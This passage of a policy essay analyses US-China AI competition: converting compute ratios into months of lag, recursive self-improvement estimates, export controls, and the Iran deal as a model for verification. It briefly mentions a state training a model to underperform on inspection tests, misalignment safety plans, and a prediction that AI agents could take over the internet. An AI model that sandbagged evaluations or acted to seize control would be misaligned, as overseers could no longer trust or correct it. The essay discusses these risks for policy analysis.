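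Suppose the follower starts six months behind, and the leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one. The backward-looking lag, or the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, has grown to nine months. The forward-looking lag, or the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level at the old pace, has grown to 18 months. Lags are usually quoted looking backward, which would show an increase of three months rather than 12. Estimates based on released models could miss nearly all of the increase for a while.

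Chinese laboratories may have sped up too. They can use American models for research while they have access to them, as Anthropic says Alibaba did, and they can also use their own models. METR studied only Anthropic, so outsiders don't know how the speed-up is distributed across laboratories.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

A doubled pace isn't yet a runaway. If AI makes research twice as fast and the effect stops there, the leader gains a larger but limited advantage. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the acceleration would continue by itself, with no growth in human researchers or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

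returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Eth and Davidson estimated the first quantity. The second is how much a better model adds to research, and the third is how much better algorithms add to the next model. The product of the three is the size of each improvement relative to the one that caused it. If the product is above 1, improvements grow each time around the loop, as in the toy model, and if it is below 1, they shrink and the effect fades.

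Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity to 1 and take 6.5 for the third from Epoch AI's data. The condition then holds if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops "are not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting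 stronger.

The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains imply 2 to 4 percent per point, so the loop would have to be roughly three and a half to seven times stronger to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam reaches a similar estimate of five to ten times in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but one of the estimates they cite has it growing tenfold once all stages of development are included. If only that input changes, the returns to research rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, below their 9 percent estimate of the gain. The threshold could also be higher than 15 percent. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research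 compute spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster than they assume, the returns to research are lower, which raises the threshold.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the coauthors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The loop was probably too weak in mid-2026, but nobody can say by how much.

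METR's November report weakens part of the sceptics' case. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's arguments in September was that progress showed no sign of accelerating yet, but at Anthropic it now shows signs of doing so. His other arguments stand, most importantly that AI research has diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of it costs more than the last. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within about three years.

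This leaves τ, the most important number in the toy model, unknown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentator puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line, because adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an extreme scenario may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. A government that doesn't know whether τ is two years or two months can't tell whether its six-month lead is worth 25 percent more compute or four times as much.

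### When experiments set the pace

The main objection to a runaway is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A laboratory that gets ten times as many good ideas but can test only as many as before won't progress ten times as fast.

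If experiments are the limit, the second factor of *A* disappears from the toy model, and growth is exponential at a rate set by compute. A follower with the same compute stays behind by the same ratio, 2.8 in the earlier example. A follower with twice the compute draws level in six months, and the leader's growth can't run away before then. Because the input ratio now determines who will be ahead in the long run, it matters more and the head start matters less.

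Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms increase capability only until *A* reaches *T*. Capability then stays at *T*² until the laboratory gets more chips. If two states have both reached this limit and one has three times as much training compute as the other, it is nine times as capable, regardless of which started first.

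Reality is probably less extreme, but some evidence points this way. One study finds that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many of the best ideas work only at large scale, a laboratory can't discover or use them with small experiments. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for ideas suited to large models because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different ideas.

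Eth and Davidson accept that the limit exists but doubt that it would prevent rapid progress. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They respond similarly to the objection that training a new model takes months, since a more efficient method can train an equally good model in less time. Training time matters for the bottom row of the table. If every generation needs three months of training, the leader can't pass through many generations in its last month, so a six-month lead is unlikely to produce a sevenfold advantage that quickly.

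There is little direct evidence on how well AI researchers can replace compute. One attempt to measure this was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the evidence for this and some other conclusions.

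Chips are needed to run automated researchers as well as experiments. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Business Today. A state with a sixth of its rival's chips can run only about a sixth as many automated researchers of a given kind, however many talented people it has. As AI takes over more research, today's rough equality in human talent would therefore count for less.

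How much this hurts the smaller state depends on what many agents can do together. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. If the next advance is a single hard idea, a short lead in model quality matters more than a large number of chips. Extra compute then adds little speed, as in the last column of the table, so making up six months takes a great deal of it. The side with more chips has the edge if the advance instead needs thousands of routine improvements.

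Both effects currently favour the United States over China, because American laboratories have better models and more compute. If research depends on chips, as in the toy model, China can't close a six-month gap on its own with a fraction of American compute. It can stay close only by learning from American progress, which becomes harder if the fastest progress happens in models that nobody outside the laboratory can use. If two rivals had nearly equal compute, a runaway would favour whichever started first, but if progress were limited by experiments, a follower with slightly more compute would slowly catch up.

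Self-acceleration could also start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no compute, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other process. During the spurt, a leader six months ahead would pull away quickly, and its rival would have good reason to fear that the gap would keep growing. But a rival that reached the same algorithms six months later would get the same boost, and most of the gap would close. A lead that looked decisive during the spurt would therefore be useful only if the leader acted while it lasted.

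## Which definition could rival states write into policy or an agreement?

A state that fears a rival's lead could try to limit that lead in advance, through an agreement or export controls. Either way, officials have to write a measure of the lead into a legal text, and a clause about months works very differently from one about chips.

### Four tests for a clause

For a clause to be usable, each side must be able to check the other's compliance, cheating must be hard, the clause's meaning must stay the same as technology changes, and it must limit what the parties fear.

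Chips do better on the first test. Large data centres are hard to hide because they are buildings that use a lot of electricity, sellers keep records, and inspectors could count the machines without learning what runs on them. Nobody can inspect a lag this way, because a state can keep the file containing its best model secret. Even if the state hands over a model for testing, it can train the model to fail questions that the model could otherwise answer. To rule that out, inspectors would need access to the state's most valuable software.

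Without inspectors, though, a definition based on chips loses much of this advantage. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese computing power puts the ratio between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, that range equals a lag of 5 to 10 months. Estimates of Kimi K3's backward-looking lag ran from about 1 to 6 months, a range just as wide. Inspections would greatly narrow the range for computing power but would do very little to narrow the one for Kimi K3's lag.

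States can cheat on either an input ratio or a lag. American Action Forum notes that enforcers can't track AI chips at scale and that buyers get around controls through subsidiaries and intermediaries. Dmitri Alperovitch's written testimony to a House committee describes a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro whom prosecutors accuse of diverting about $2.5 billion in AI servers to China through front companies. A state can also respect a limit on chips and improve its algorithms instead, which breaks no rule but makes the limit less of a constraint on what its AI can do. Cheating on a lag is even easier because a state wouldn't have to move anything across a border. A leader bound by a maximum lead would want its best model to look weaker than it is, and so would a follower that was promised extra chips if it fell too far behind.

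The meaning of both definitions also changes over time. A cap on the number of chips allows more computing power as chips improve. A ratio avoids this because both sides' totals are in the same unit, but the lead in months that it represents changes with the speed of progress. The leader can do more with a six-month lead if AI speeds up research, and the tests that define the lag become less useful.

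Lags do better on the last test, because governments usually fear something that would happen at a particular time. Alperovitch warns that the country that first crosses the threshold of recursive self-improvement will have an advantage that "may never be closed". Washington also talks about the race in units of time. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in 2022. It later fell to months and, after the Chinese releases of July 2026, seemingly to weeks. But scaling01 had just calculated a much longer lag of four to five months for Kimi K3 on the ECI, so a clause tied to the lag would have led to a dispute over which figure to use. A count of chips relates to a different fear, that the rival could run far more copies of an equally good model.

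### Both definitions in American export policy

American chip policy once aimed at a fixed lead. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said the country must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The United States introduced its first broad export controls on AI chips a month later.

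Sullivan was talking about chips, but the change is also relevant to AI models. The old rule was effectively a lead time, since chip designers release a new generation every year or two. Because it included a number, officials could tell when the lead was big enough and allow sales of everything older. "As large as possible" sets no such threshold. Export officials can still work with it because they only need to know that a larger lead is better, but it would be useless in an agreement because no outcome could satisfy it.

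The second Trump administration returned to a fixed lead. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) reports that officials planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". In January 2026 they added a ratio. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 or a similar chip to China must show that the total processing performance it exports to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers of the same product since its launch.

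This is a ratio of 2 to 1, but for one product at a time. It leaves out Huawei's chips, the chips China already has and the newer chips that only Americans can buy. The cap is easy to verify because a company can prove compliance from its own sales records, but it is a poor measure of the balance between the two countries. The total it allows is also unclear. AI Frontiers estimates that the rule could allow as many as 2 million H200s, more than twice the estimate of 890,000 that Ostrovsky reports. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

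In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed holding China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's (Moolenaar 2025). The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, his April 2026 draft bill, lowered the limit to 5 percent and included chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (Moolenaar 2026). The draft uses the first definition of parity, making it American policy to stop any adversary from acquiring an amount of AI hardware that "approaches parity" with the United States.

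The conversion formula gives a rough value in months for each of these ratios.

| Rule or proposal | Ratio, US to China | Equivalent lag if *g* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 rule, January 2026 (one product at a time) | 2 | 3 months |
| AI Frontiers' target | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 months |
| Moolenaar's letter, August 2025 | 10 | 10 months |
| Moolenaar's draft bill, April 2026 | 20 | 13 months |

Moolenaar's second proposal is twice as strict as his first but adds only about three months to the lead. It is also stricter than the United States could enforce by itself. China has about 17 percent of the American total by ChinaTalk's count and about 7 percent by Epoch AI's count of chips owned, so it is already over the 5 percent limit. Officials would then refuse every licence by default, but this wouldn't bring China's share down to the limit, because Huawei doesn't need an American licence to make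 chips in China. A state can cap its own sales to a rival, but it needs the rival's agreement to cap the rival's total.

Under the draft, officials would estimate China's hardware once a year and set new limits from the result. AI Frontiers criticises annual estimates because a wrong figure would lead officials to approve or block a year's worth of orders, and the chips would stay in use for years after anyone noticed the error. Such errors are likely, given that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while AI Frontiers cites a SemiAnalysis figure of about 800,000. AI Frontiers suggests that officials decide beforehand whether selling too many chips or too few would be worse, and set the ratio accordingly.

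### How the Iran deal turned a year into a number of centrifuges

Negotiators have already combined the two kinds of definition, in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers, including the United States and China. The United States wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. It estimated that time at two to three months in 2015 and wanted at least a year, so that other countries could detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond.

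The deal itself limited equipment and material. For ten years Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, the IR-1. For 15 years it could keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a concentration of no more than 3.67 percent. The link between the aim and the limits is a simple division:

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does per year)

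Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units, and an IR-1 centrifuge does a little under one unit a year. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running, which could do roughly 9,000 units a year. It also had a large stock of low-enriched uranium, in which most of the work was already done, so a first bomb needed only about 1,500 more units, or two months' work. The 300 kilograms that the deal allowed were about a quarter of what one bomb requires, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium and do about 4,500 units. That would take about a year with the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed. By these rounded figures, the deal had to limit both centrifuges and stockpiled uranium to lengthen the time to a first bomb from two months to a year.

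If better centrifuges each worked five times as fast, the same 5,060 machines would need about ten weeks. The negotiators therefore restricted research on newer models and had Iran store its spare machines under international monitoring. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that once Iran was free to install advanced centrifuges, in about the thirteenth year of the agreement, breakout time could shrink almost to zero.

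Breakout time shrank much sooner. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran broke the limits one after another. It installed faster centrifuges and built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. By February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days. The faster centrifuges caused only part of the drop. The richer stockpile also reduced the enrichment work remaining, and Iran might have kept to the limits longer if the United States had stayed in the deal. But the limit of 5,060 centrifuges corresponded to a breakout time of a year only if they were the slower IR-1s.

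### From a tolerable lag to a permitted ratio

Two rivals in AI could start in the same way, with a length of time. The leader would name the shortest lead it could accept and the follower the longest lag. If the leader's minimum is below the follower's maximum, they have room for a deal. They would then turn the months into a ratio by reversing the conversion formula:

permitted ratio = *g*^(*L*/12)

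where *L* is the lag in months and *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

| Agreed lag | Ratio if *g* = 5 | Ratio if *g* = 15 | Ratio if *g* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 12 months | 5 | 15 | 30 |

Suppose the leader insists on a lead of at least three months and the follower won't accept more than six. If *g* is 15, the leader may have between 2 and 3.9 times as much effective compute as the follower. ChinaTalk estimates that the present ratio in chips is about 6 to 1, so to reach that range the United States would have to sell China more chips or hold back its own purchases.

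The ratio in the table also includes algorithms, which inspectors can't see. If the leader's algorithms were twice as efficient as the follower's, keeping the lag to six months would limit the leader to 1.9 times the follower's chip total. The parties would have to negotiate the efficiency factor as well as *g*, and each would have reasons to argue for a figure that suited it.

They would also have to revise the ratio as growth changed. If *g* fell from 15 to 5, a leader with 3.9 times the compute would be about ten months ahead instead of six, and would have to cut that to 2.2 times. If *g* rose to 30, the same leader would be less than five months ahead and could increase it to 5.5 times. The leader would then have a bad incentive, because it could keep more chips by advancing the technology faster. Fixing the growth rate in the agreement would remove the incentive, but that would be much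 more ambitious than limiting a ratio.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for any deal meant to slow AI down. Suppose two states have a ratio of 6 to 1 and agree to slow growth in effective compute from 15-fold to threefold a year, leaving their chips as they are. The ratio stays the same, but the follower's lag rises from 8 months to about 20, so it waits a year longer for each new capability. If the follower measures parity in months and the leader measures it in ratios, the follower would see the slowdown as a trick and the leader could honestly say that nothing had changed.

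### Where the analogy with Iran fails

The biggest difference between the two cases is that physics fixes the amount of enrichment work needed for a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year as algorithms improve. A laboratory can install a better algorithm overnight on chips that look the same to an inspector. The Iran deal could hold the output per centrifuge steady by allowing only one model. An AI agreement could do the same for chips only if the parties also stopped research on algorithms, which they could hardly verify.

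Breakout time also measures the distance to a known threshold, since states know roughly how much uranium a bomb takes. With AI, nobody knows in advance which model will be able to do something decisive. A lag measures the distance between two moving competitors, so the follower's position can worsen even when it does everything it planned.

Iran couldn't copy enriched uranium, but a state can steal a model by copying it, so a limit on chips would also need protection against theft. Iran also enriched uranium at only two sites, while ordinary companies in both rival states use AI chips in many data centres for work unrelated to the race.

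The Iran deal's method is still useful. Negotiators can agree on the time they want, limit things that inspectors can count, and say openly how they derived the limits from that time. In AI they would need to revise that calculation far more often, and each revision would reopen the negotiations.

### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can use its lead to slow down. If it is six months ahead and stops completely, a follower that keeps up its pace will catch up in six months. The lead lasts a year if the leader works at half speed, and two years if it moves a quarter of its research effort to safety. It might last somewhat longer, because a follower that copies the leader's models has less to copy while the leader holds back. But a leader that believed it was six months ahead when it was only three months ahead could slow down too much and fall behind.

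In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) grades strategies by how much time of this kind is available. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives researchers about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support and limited compute. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Plan C assumes that the leading company is responsible and that its leaders would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

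These periods correspond to very different ratios. If *g* is 15, a lead of two to nine months requires between 1.6 and 7.6 times the follower's effective compute, which is about where the United States is now. A one-year lead requires 15 times as much, and a three-year lead more than 3,000 times. No export control could produce the upper end of Plan B at the present pace, so a government that wanted a three-year lead would have to slow AI progress in general or use other means to keep its rival from developing AI. Plan A's ten years aren't a lead, because everyone slows down together.

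Compute also determines whether the leader can rebuild a lead it has used up. If research speed is proportional to compute, a leader with twice the follower's chips could regain a six-month lead in six months, but a leader with only as many chips as the follower could not regain it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for both a slower pace and a large lead in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of September 2026. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless developers slow down, and wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", nearly the same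 phrase as Sullivan's. To protect that lead, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

The two requests are compatible if the lead is meant to give a company time to slow down, since a company with no lead can't do so without falling behind. They conflict if the lead must always be as large as possible, because every month of caution shrinks it. China can't tell whether an American lead is a reserve for safety work or an attempt at dominance until it sees whether the leader slows down.

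### A guaranteed lag as permanent inferiority

Chinese officials and state media saw the essay as an attempt at dominance. An editorial in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted by KPBS, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. China's Commerce Ministry, responding to the American accusations about distillation, said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry".

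Goldstein and Salib think China will reject any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026). A Townhall columnist met a similar attitude in Beijing (*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, 2026). When he mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

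The objection is a good one, because a fixed lag puts the follower at a growing disadvantage if there is runaway growth, as in the toy model. The agreement would protect the follower least when it most needed protection, and the leader would then have the strongest reason to break the agreement. This is Powell's commitment problem again, with the follower as the declining state.

A lag that shrinks on a schedule would answer part of the objection. The parties could agree on a lag of six months now and none in three years. If *g* stayed at 15, the permitted ratio would fall from 3.9 to 1.0 over that time. Iran accepted a position well below its negotiating partners' partly because its limits had end dates and partly because it got sanctions relief. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and Amodei, who is more open to a deal than most, writes that a Chinese lead would be a grave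 danger. The schedule would end in equality rather than a Chinese lead, but an official who trusts neither the chip count nor the estimate of the lag might not want to come that close.

The leader could also offer the follower something in return for its consent, most obviously American chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Trump doesn't seem to have received anything from China for allowing H200 sales, a decision Sullivan described as the United States "literally handing away our advantage". Goldstein and Salib recommend threatening to throttle trade instead. But China could do the same, as Kyle Chan points out in NDTV, because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths and American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

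### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts.

Pressure for something more ambitious grew in 2026. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare for pacing automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress saw the meeting planned for September as a chance to signal that the governments take pacing seriously, and argued that a deal would require mutual self-interest but not trust. But ten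 days before he was due to meet Xi, Trump called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

After the summit, on 25 September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither limits anyone's chips or models. The two governments could agree to them, as they did to the Lima accord, without settling how far apart they are, because a rule about who may launch a nuclear weapon or when to report an accident is the same for the leader and the follower.
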